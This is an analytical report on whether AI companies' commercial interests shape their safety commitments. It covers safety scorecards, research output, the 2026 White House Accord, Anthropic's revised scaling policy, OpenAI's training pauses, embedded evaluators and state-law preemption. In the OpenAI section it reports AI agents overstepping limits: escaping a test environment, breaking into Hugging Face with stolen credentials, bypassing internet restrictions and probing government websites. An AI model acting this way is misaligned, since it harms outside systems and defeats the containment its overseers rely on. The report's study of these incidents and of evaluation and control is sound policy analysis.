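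Developers of closed models averaged 1.90, compared with 0.64 for the four that mainly release open weights, and Meta fell in between. Business model appears to have a strong effect, but survey participation or country could also explain the gap. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places, and none of the four open-weight developers is American. xAI keeps its current models closed but scored about as badly as the open-weight developers. Z.ai answered the survey but finished only 0.01 points ahead of Alibaba, so answering was not enough to earn a good grade.

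Mistral told Axios that the method penalizes open models, because the businesses that use them decide which safeguards to add. This is a reasonable objection to grading an open model only on its built-in safeguards, but it does not fully explain Mistral's results, because any developer can publish a safety framework or a whistleblower protection policy. Mistral got an F for its safety framework, while Meta, which also releases open-weight models, earned a C-. Mistral had signed the whole EU code of practice a year earlier, so its signature was a poor guide to how the experts would judge its conduct. In NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, the institute's president, Max Tegmark, describes repeated failed attempts to get Mistral to answer the survey.

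The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anthropic's revision of its safety framework is one example. These companies earn money in different ways, so their main source of revenue does not explain why all four changed their pledges. Competition is a better explanation, as in the testing game, especially because some made their revised pledges depend on what rivals do.

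Between 2024 and 2026, the same four companies also gradually reversed earlier bans on military uses of their AI. A commercial motive is easier to see here because defence contracts bring in money, but executives may also have come to believe that their governments needed the technology.

Axios notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of them, Sneha Revanur, founded the advocacy group Encode. Nathan Calvin, also of Encode, criticized Anthropic's draft bill. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the ranking would change without the advocates' grades.

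This kind of bias probably affects the overall level of the grades more than the companies' ranking. An expert who thinks nobody knows how to control superhuman AI will give every company a low grade for existential safety. But the ranking may also favour companies whose leaders agree with the experts. For example, the institute criticizes Mistral's leaders for playing down frontier risk, a criticism of their opinions as much as of the company's conduct.

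The grades also take lobbying into account. The institute advises OpenAI and Google DeepMind to align their policy positions with their stated safety commitments to improve their scores. This complicates research on the link between business models and regulation, because a finding that high-scoring companies support stricter laws would partly reflect how the experts graded them.

### Measuring disclosure and measuring safety

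Both sets of scores depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. Suppose two companies have each done 20 of the 30 things in the White House study, but one publishes evidence of 18 and the other of 10. They will score 60% and 33%. The business model could produce such a gap without affecting safety, because a bank that buys access to a model may ask for its safety documents, while someone using a free chatbot rarely does.

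The Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025) attributes the gap between the best and worst companies partly to "limited disclosure". Published evidence can also make a company look safer than it is. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) warns that leading developers are disclosing less and that independent tests do not always confirm what they report.

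Testing the models directly avoids some of this problem. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. This is some evidence that open-weight developers' low grades reflect more than missing paperwork. Mistral could still object that a customer would add safeguards before using the model. No test of a model's behaviour can show whether its developer protects the weights or would hold back a dangerous successor.

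### What companies publish research about

A company's research shows which safety problems it was willing to spend money on and discuss in public. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compares papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities. The researchers counted 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and used a language model to identify 1,178 about safety and reliability. The paper's breakdown lists only 8,261 papers in total. The difference is exactly 1,178, so the researchers either counted the safety papers twice or left them out of the breakdown's totals.

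Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper and half of its citations. On this measure, the companies published fewer papers than the universities (1,527 versus 3,578) but had more citations (about 120,000 versus about 79,000). Google DeepMind alone had more citations than the four most-cited universities combined. In safety research, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the universities.

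A single paper can substantially change the citation counts. The researchers note that their data seem to omit an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions, which had 13,000 citations. Including it would have raised OpenAI's total by almost three-quarters. Google wrote 63% of the companies' papers, so "corporate research" mostly means Google's research. Meta's share is probably too low, because the researchers did not collect papers from its website.

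Strauss and colleagues argue that companies concentrate on testing and adjusting models before release and neglect the harms that occur once people use them. The researchers blame commercial incentives, since studying those harms could expose a company to lawsuits or put off customers. To measure this, they searched titles and abstracts for words connected with high-risk uses and harms, and found matches in 4% of the companies' papers, compared with 6% of the universities'.

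That difference is too small to support much of the commercial explanation. The universities did not sell chatbots, yet 94% of their papers also did not match. The companies would have needed only about 26 more papers over five years to reach the universities' rate. The results for individual topics, converted here to papers per 1,000, also fit the explanation poorly.

| Topic | Universities | Companies |
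|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 15 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 15 | 5 |
| Finance | 10 | 6 |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 8 | 16 |
| Influence on users and related behaviour, such as persuasion and flattery | 4 | 4 |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 4 | 3 |
| Audits and disclosure | 4 | 5 |
| Copyright | 1 | 1 |

Medicine and misinformation account for the whole gap. On the other six topics combined, the companies published 35 papers per 1,000 and the universities published 32. Universities often have medical schools and hospitals, which could explain the difference in medicine without any commercial motive at the companies.

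A narrower commercial explanation fits better. Companies published twice as often as universities on accuracy, and customers will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes. They published much less on misinformation, which mostly harms people other than the customer. We would expect this pattern from Tsoy's model of chatbot providers. But the companies wrote only 8 papers on misinformation and 24 on accuracy, and nobody predicted the pattern before seeing the data.

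The emphasis on testing before release is not clearly commercial either. Strauss and colleagues used language models to sort the papers on testing, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with models in use. They report a similar split for companies and universities. Their second explanation is that many AI researchers worry about existential risk and therefore study the model itself as the source of danger. Counting papers cannot separate this worry from a commercial motive, because both would lead companies to study models before release.

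The strongest remaining argument for a commercial motive concerns what companies keep private. The researchers left out system cards (the reports that developers publish with new models), and companies may study harms without publishing the results. Google published far fewer papers in 2024 than in 2023, possibly to keep its findings from competitors. When no paper appears, outsiders cannot tell whether a company ignored a harm or studied it in secret. Strauss and colleagues propose giving independent researchers access to usage data, which would help answer that question whatever the companies' motives.

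### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* names the six as Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

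The signatories sell chips, advertising, subscriptions and metered access. Companies with these different interests signed the same promises, so the signatures provide little evidence about the influence of their business models. The promises may simply demand little from any of them. They would be hardest for Meta and Nvidia to keep in full, because the signatories agreed to monitor their models during deployment, and a developer cannot monitor an open-weight model that someone else is running.

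The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the text. The next table assesses how far an outsider could check each promise.

| Promise | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| Monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment | Very little, unless the company publishes its results |
| Ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways | Failures, if a victim or the company reports them; never success |
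| Empower an internal team to check the controls and fix problems | Whether the team exists, if the company names it; hardly ever whether managers listen to it |
| Work with an independent external auditor or evaluator | Who it is, if the company says so; not what it found, unless someone publishes the findings |
| Give an independent board committee oversight of the controls | Whether it exists and who sits on it, especially at listed companies |
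| Meet regularly to set standards and best practices | Whether the companies publish any standards |

The board committee is the easiest promise to check, but its independence could be limited. Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so directors who displease him may not keep their seats. The external audit could matter most, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord provides for neither a common government-appointed auditor nor a single testing method. A company could hire a lenient evaluator, give it a narrow task and still say truthfully that it had kept its promise. The auditor reports to the company's board committee, and the quoted terms do not require anyone to publish its findings.

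Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and open to public verification. The accord is better targeted than the 2023 commitments because it addresses companies that train and deploy frontier models, but it is no easier to verify. According to its text, turning the promises into law later "may make sense".

xAI's signature gives outsiders a useful test of the accord. In July the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team, and two months later Musk promised to empower one to check the company's controls. If xAI now names such a team and describes its powers, the accord may have changed something. Most of the other signatories already had people doing this work, so it will be harder to tell whether the accord made any difference to them.

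## What firms did when their commercial position changed

When researchers compare firms at one moment, they can't easily separate the effects of commercial interest from those of founders' beliefs. Following a single firm over time separates them somewhat better, because a firm's revenue usually changes faster than its founders and culture do. Anthropic's revenue in all of 2023 was $41 million. In the third quarter of 2026, under the same chief executive, it took in that much about every five hours. If commercial interest drives how a firm acts on safety rules, its conduct should change as its business does.

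### How process tracing works

Social scientists call this kind of study process tracing. A researcher picks one decision, lists the possible explanations, and works out what each predicts about the timing, the wording and the people who pushed for it. The most useful evidence is what only one explanation predicts. For example, if a firm drafted a policy before it was sued, the lawsuit did not prompt the draft.

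| Explanation | What should come shortly before the change | What the firm should keep |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial interest | A rise in the cost of the old policy, such as a launch it would delay | Commitments that cost little |
| Belief about risk | New evidence about a danger, or about what reduces it | Costly safeguards that it still thinks useful |
| Legal or political pressure | An investigation, a lawsuit or an official threat | Whatever satisfies the authority concerned |

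These explanations can all be partly true of the same decision. A firm can also drop a safeguard because it decides the safeguard does little good, even if it has come to think AI is more dangerous.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, the earliest of the industry's safety frameworks, in September 2023, pledging not to train or deploy a dangerous model until adequate safeguards were ready. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026.

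The following comparison draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund of the governance institute GovAI.

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic would not train or deploy it | Anthropic will delay a "highly capable" model if it has a clear lead, or if all its close competitors have strong safeguards |
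| Competitors with weaker safeguards | An escape clause let Anthropic lower its own | Anthropic starts from a lower level and goes further if others do |
| Protections already in use | Required | Required |
| Protection of model weights against theft by governments | Required for future, more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Overviews of reports on capabilities and safeguards | A risk report every three to six months and a list of non-binding goals |

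A model counts as highly capable only if it could fully automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top research teams. The commitments to delay may therefore not apply for some time. Anthropic also decides whether it has a lead and whether its competitors' safeguards are strong.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, it could not determine from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, a single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements, since the research organization RAND considered the highest level of security for model weights "currently not possible".

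Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports the remark. He is describing the same problem as in the testing game, where a careful firm loses ground to a careless one.

The best evidence of how the decision was made is *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal essay by Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of the policy. Karnofsky writes that he began pushing for the change in February 2025, so the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in February 2026 cannot have prompted his push. The dispute could still have affected the board's decision to accept the proposal a year later.

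Karnofsky attributes the change to the old policy's bad design, rather than to a belief that current models were very dangerous or a recent loss of hope for regulation. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then without a long pause. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, because admitting otherwise could have been extremely damaging to the company. He does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgments under that pressure.

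That admission is against Anthropic's interest, which makes it more credible than the rest of the essay. It also supports the commercial explanation, because the firm dropped the pledge when keeping it was likely to become expensive soon. Earlier versions show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its stricter security standard for the first time and, in the same month, narrowed it so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that such insiders mattered little to the threats in question. Karnofsky thinks that protecting the weights from skilled employees with authorized access would have been unrealistic in the time available.

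Some of the history is evidence against a commercial motive. The original escape clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024, Anthropic broadened it to cover any competitor about to reach a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Most of the company's revenue growth came later, so its executives already doubted the wisdom of stopping alone when they had much less money to lose. But the company was already competing for customers and investors in 2024, so the timing doesn't rule out a commercial motive.

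Anthropic also kept some safeguards that cost it money. Its filters against chemical and biological weapons sometimes block legitimate requests, and Karnofsky describes the work of handling customers' complaints and requests for exemptions. A firm that cared only about sales would have weakened these filters first, so Anthropic's beliefs about what reduces risk better explain why it kept them.

Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic could have made less demanding commitments in place of the pledge, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before deploying models above a certain capability level, but it didn't. They also argue that a company that says only collective action can keep AI safe should be pushing harder for regulation. Anthropic's donations to Public First Action fit its stated reasoning, but its leaked draft bill fits less well because it limited the government's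 power to stop a model.

Most plausibly, the approaching commercial cost forced a decision, and the people making it sincerely thought that accepting the cost would do little for safety. Karnofsky does not separate the two considerations. He wants the most risk reduction for each unit of "business pain", so when a safeguard's commercial cost rises, he has a reason to think less of it as a safety measure.

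He also predicted that no frontier developer would pause or slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like the old one. A rival paused within six months, but in response to an accident rather than a threshold.

### OpenAI before and after the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's 2025 restructuring turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a non-profit foundation and gave investors ordinary shares in place of capped returns. In early 2026 it began showing advertisements, and Reuters reported that by October it was preparing a public share offering. These changes made OpenAI more like an ordinary technology company, so the simplest commercial theory predicts that it would have become more resistant to regulation.

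OpenAI's public position moved in the opposite direction. It had opposed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 53 in 2025, before the restructuring was complete. In September 2026 it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. This change came about two months after an accident, whereas its dependence on customers and investors had grown gradually over the year.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The break-in gave OpenAI's staff new evidence about the danger, but it also put the company under pressure from politicians and regulators. Both the belief explanation and the political one predict a change soon afterwards, so we can't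 use the timing to decide between them.

OpenAI's internal actions are more informative. On August 18, it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful behaviour) for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company's largest planned training run stayed on hold until August 28. Outsiders were demanding an explanation and better containment, but few could have known enough to ask for a halt to particular training runs, so the pause is somewhat better evidence that OpenAI's own staff were worried.

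A second pause followed in September. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that an agent in a training run had got around internet restrictions and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and tool use by its most capable models. An Associated Press report linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites during the summer. The difference matters for explaining the pause, because an incident involving government websites would have created far more political pressure than a conversation with a chatbot.

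OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $10 billion, and the company was falling behind its own revenue targets. If the model would have raised sales by a tenth, each month of delay cost OpenAI roughly $330 million in sales.

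This was one of the most expensive things any developer did for safety in 2026, but it is ambiguous evidence of concern for public safety, because a firm without that concern might have made the same decision. Business customers do not want an agent that enters systems it has no permission to use, so the behavior found in testing also made GPT-6.1 Astra a worse product. The planned share offering gave the firm a reason to avoid delay, because investors pay for growth, but also a reason to avoid another break-in, which could have ruined the offering.

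Calling for mandatory rules cost OpenAI little, because it would have to pay for compliance only if Congress acted, and its rivals would have to pay too. Part of its September position was also old, as OpenAI had been asking since 2025 for federal law to replace state law. The new part was its public willingness to accept binding duties. To judge how much that meant, we would need to know which bills the company supported and whether it accepted penalties in them.

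California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the Hugging Face break-in, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the break-in one of 80 known incidents and blamed it on a culture that puts growth before safety. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major developer had found.

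Bonta's commercial explanation of the accident is so far only an allegation, but his suit could produce much better evidence than is now public. If the court orders OpenAI to hand over internal messages, they may show whether anyone at the company raised concerns about the test environment before July and whether a manager overruled them to save time.

### Amodei, Altman and Zuckerberg on pacing

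On September 12, Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay proposing that outside evaluators work inside each company, that developers coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators regardless of what others did. The same day, Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself and said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

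Anthropic's unconditional promise covered the least demanding of the three steps, admitting evaluators, which takes staff time and gives up some secrecy. The company would lose market share if it slowed down while competitors did not. The February policy also combines modest commitments that apply whatever competitors do with more demanding ones that depend on competitors' actions. Both a sincere firm that feared being undercut and a firm that wanted credit for caution while giving up little would arrange their promises this way.

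The proposal for coordination is hard to reconcile with what Karnofsky wrote in February. He did not see the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat another firm's pause as an opportunity. This was his own view rather than Anthropic's, but he had just written the company's policy on the subject. By September, developers had disclosed several break-ins by their own models, and Anthropic had begun earning considerably more than OpenAI.

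The leading firm has the most to gain from an agreement that keeps every firm in its current position. Karnofsky himself observed that the leader in a race is the most credible party to offer a draw. Commercial interest could therefore explain why Anthropic proposed pacing in September and not earlier. It explains Altman's agreement less easily, because OpenAI would have been accepting second place in revenue. Altman was also under heavy pressure after the Hugging Face attack, and agreeing in principle committed him to slow down only if others did.

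ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg disagreed, implying that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointing out that Meta had delayed a model of its own. His position suits Meta's advertising business. It also suits Meta as a developer that is behind, since a binding agreement could stop it from catching up.

The delay gives Zuckerberg's argument some support, because Meta held back a model without any agreement. But a company can blame safety for a product that is late for other reasons. To count the delay as a costly signal, outsiders would need the test results, or at least a description of what Meta fixed before release.

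### Whether the evaluators got the access they were promised

Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work within a company, where they can examine training and internal use as well as the finished model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. It also argues that some risks depend as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo's business is evaluating AI models, and it later became an embedded evaluator at OpenAI, so it has an interest in the idea. Its point about the timing of tests still holds.

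Anthropic's first choice of evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies had run a joint business group since an agreement in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that nobody with other significant business with a developer should evaluate it. Anthropic itself lists independence as a requirement for a good evaluator.

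Anthropic's second decision was better. On October 15, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the non-profit METR had started work with "employee-like access". OpenAI followed on November 16 with four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The next table compares the terms. METR's terms at Anthropic come from the company, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. The OpenAI terms come mainly from the assessors and from Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

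| Term | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and time | Six people with company computers and office space | Six people for four months from Apollo; a six-week project by Transluce |
| Systems | Internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records, depending on the task |
| Conversations with employees | Included in Anthropic's description of embedded evaluation | Apparently open to only two of the four; Apollo needs OpenAI's involvement before substantive talks with staff not on an approved list |
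| Publication | No prior approval; redactions limited to areas such as customer data and some model details | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

OpenAI's programme does not provide the "employee-like access" that Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, noted that none of the assessors could read the company's internal Slack messages, where employees get much of their information. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought they might satisfy the weaker promise in the White House Accord.

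OpenAI had also fired three employees who worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two outside evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to quietly abandon. The published terms support his main complaint, though he may hold a grudge over being fired. OpenAI responded that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

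Apollo Research won the right to say publicly when OpenAI removes evidence from a report or refuses to confirm a statement, and to explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential to the arrangement. The right makes it harder for OpenAI to hide a bad result, because readers would know that something was missing. Goodfire's role is less like an audit. OpenAI says Goodfire's work will be mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

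Altman's public promise and the accord are more likely causes of OpenAI's assessment programme than California's lawsuit, which came too late to prompt it. OpenAI announced the programme on the day Bonta sued, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is dated three days before the suit, and the negotiations must have started earlier still. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* claims that OpenAI admitted political pressure had forced it to act, but the statement it quotes says only that the assessments "also support" commitments under the accord.

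By December 2026, Anthropic had largely kept its promise on evaluators and OpenAI had kept part of its own. Neither had promised to slow down alone, so neither broke a promise by continuing to develop models. Altman's pledge was a poor guide to what OpenAI would do. He gave up almost nothing by making it, and the burdens of full access would have come later.

The timing made Anthropic's decision to admit METR riskier. The company listed its shares in November, and METR's staff arrived about a month before investors set a price, with permission to publish what they found. A damaging report could have cost the company a lot of money. But METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the company had some idea of what to expect. Investors may also have found the outside scrutiny reassuring. Admitting METR is still the clearest case in these sequences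 of a firm accepting a risk it could have put off until after the share sale.

### What unusual ownership achieved

OpenAI and Anthropic both adopted unusual ownership forms because their founders worried that pursuing profit would lead to unsafe decisions. In *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance*, law professors McDonnell and Rozenshtein (2024) examined whether such forms can work. They thought the benefit corporation on its own would do little to stop managers who used the public interest as a pretext.

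They were more hopeful about giving control to people who don't profit from the business, as OpenAI did with its non-profit board and Anthropic with its Long-Term Benefit Trust. Studies of companies controlled by foundations, which are common in Denmark, generally find that they perform about as well financially as ordinary companies, often with somewhat less risk. There is less evidence on whether they do less harm to society, but it is fairly positive.

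If this kind of control protects safety, the board or trust should sometimes overrule managers when safety and profit conflict. OpenAI's board tried something like this in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. Microsoft quickly offered jobs to him and Greg Brockman, and many of OpenAI's researchers would probably have followed. Altman returned within a week, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. The board had the legal authority to remove him, but it could not keep the staff and investors, and the company was worth little without them.

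Anthropic's board unanimously approved the February 2026 policy, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge*, a summary of TIME's report. Any directors the trust had chosen by then therefore voted to drop the pledge. The policy requires the board to consult the trust about changes but not to get its consent. Version 3.0 did give the trust one new power. The trust, as well as the board, must approve the risk report if Anthropic justifies going ahead with a model partly because competitors' models are already dangerous.

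A unanimous vote does not prove that the board was weak, because directors who care about safety may have agreed with Karnofsky. A trust can also prevent reckless plans earlier, by choosing directors to whom managers would not propose them. Public records would not show either of these. The best evidence that the trust matters would be a case in which it opposed the founders and won, and no such case is public.

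Comparison with ordinary companies also gives little support to the claim that a firm's legal structure affects how it handles safety. Google and Meta, which have conventional ownership or a controlling founder, weakened their pledges to pause just as OpenAI and Anthropic did. Meta has no trust or foundation above it, but says it delayed a model for safety reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic are both benefit corporations with a non-profit body above them, yet they gave their evaluators very different access.

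McDonnell and Rozenshtein wrote in October 2024 that caution at OpenAI or Anthropic would do no good if competitors like Microsoft or Google went ahead at full speed. About 17 months later, Anthropic gave essentially this reason for dropping its pledge. Such advance predictions are rare in this field. However, McDonnell and Rozenshtein expected the pressure to come from conventional companies, and Anthropic's closest rival in 2026 was OpenAI, which also had a structure meant to restrain it.

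McDonnell and Rozenshtein suggested that governments could strengthen these structures, for example by appointing one or two directors or by regulating well-governed companies more lightly. Lighter regulation looks risky after 2026, since a regulator that had relaxed its supervision of OpenAI because of its non-profit board would have been watching it less closely when the agents escaped. They themselves warned that unusual ownership might lull regulators into doing less than they should.

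## How to assess a firm's part in making a safety rule

Anthropic and OpenAI left unusually good records of their decisions, including an essay by the man who rewrote Anthropic's safety policy. A legislative aide or journalist usually has much less evidence, perhaps a bill, a few press releases and a lobbyist's handout. The eight steps below can still show much about what a firm wanted from a rule and whether it got it.

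| Step | What to do | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the provision | Find the exact clause, version and date | Arguing about the whole bill, or about a version its sponsors have replaced |
| 2. Price it | Estimate what the clause costs or earns the firm | Counting compliance costs but forgetting delay and rivals |
| 3. Collect positions | Gather the firm's statements, proposed amendments, trade-association positions and funded groups | Reading only what the firm publishes under its own name |
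| 4. Look for contradictions | Compare those positions with each other | Calling two statements hypocritical when they concern different clauses |
| 5. Judge the technical claim | Check it as if a stranger had made it | Dismissing a true claim because it is self-interested |
| 6. Remove the commercial motive | Ask what the firm would have done without it | Treating a match between position and profit as proof of motive |
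| 7. Trace the text | Compare drafts and find out who else wanted each change | Crediting the firm with every change it asked for |
| 8. State confidence | Give a separate estimate for each claim | Giving one verdict on the firm |

The FRONTIER Act, a US House bill on the most capable AI models, is a good example to practise on because its clause on state laws has already had three versions. The participant to assess is the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google, according to CFO Dive.

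### Three versions of one clause

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan (D-MA) and Jay Obernolte (R-CA) published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would have left in place laws on how people use or deploy models. Trahan's office said the draft would override California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois.

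In July the sponsors put the safety rules into a separate bill, H.R. 9925. Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors, set rules for their own use of AI, and apply general laws that do not target developers. This version has no time limit.

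The clause would override much of California's SB 53 if "new" obligations are those added to the federal ones, but would leave it in force if they are those no state had imposed before the act. The sponsors evidently meant the first, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53 among the laws the clause targets. The July version would probably leave AB 2013 in force, because a summary of training data is not a disclosure about catastrophic risk.

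The clause also shields more companies than the act regulates. The federal duties apply only to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but Section 9 defines almost anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model as a developer. A company with only smaller models would have no federal duty to report safety incidents, and states could require it to report them only under the clause's exceptions, such as the one for laws protecting minors.

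On November 19, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline of a third version with floor preemption, which would override only weaker state laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of who would decide which law is more protective. If a state required reports on every incident within a month, and federal law required reports only on serious incidents but within a day, neither rule would be plainly stronger.

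Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. In September, Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If the bill has not passed when this Congress ends in early January, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce a new one.

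Even people who follow the subject closely mix up the versions. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that on December 1 the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized the bill's three-year preemption, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". The three-year limit is from the June draft. His objection applies even more strongly to the July bill, which would bind states indefinitely, and much less to the November outline.

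### What the clause is worth

Section 9(b) probably matters to developers more because of laws states might pass later than because of those they have already passed. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to resemble SB 53, so a developer that complies with one needs to do little more to comply with the other. But the clause would also stop states from requiring an outside safety certificate or other approval before a developer releases a model.

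Suppose a developer has $40 billion in annual revenue, and ten states pass frontier laws that each cost it $2 million a year on top of its federal duties, or $20 million in total. Suppose also that each year there is a 5% chance that a state delays a major release by four weeks. If each week of delay costs $77 million in sales, the expected loss is 0.05 × 4 × $77 million, or about $15 million a year. Section 9(b) would then be worth about $35 million a year to the developer. That is less than 0.1% of its revenue, but it is several times what OpenAI or Anthropic spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, so it could still be well worth lobbying for.

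Floor preemption would remove most of this benefit because it leaves stricter state laws in force, and those are the laws a developer has most reason to fear. It might still help a little if a strong federal law persuaded states that they did not need to go further.

Nearly every AI business model gives a company some reason to want preemption, so CCIA's support for it doesn't show whether the association was acting mainly for its advertising members or its cloud members.

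### What CCIA has said

CCIA has argued for federal preemption and against individual state bills. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto SB 5, a broad AI bill, arguing that it risked "a fragmented regulatory environment", but he signed it.

A researcher would also want to know what CCIA's members and other trade associations said. Google and Meta both asked for federal preemption in their 2025 submissions to the White House. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two other technology associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, as supporters of the June draft. But the industry was not united, and *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (Washington Examiner, 2026) lists some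 industry groups as opponents of the draft.

CCIA was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill. Its absence is weak evidence of opposition, because CCIA may have stayed silent to avoid dividing its members, or Trahan's office may not have asked it for a quote. Any amendments that CCIA or its members proposed privately would be the most informative evidence.

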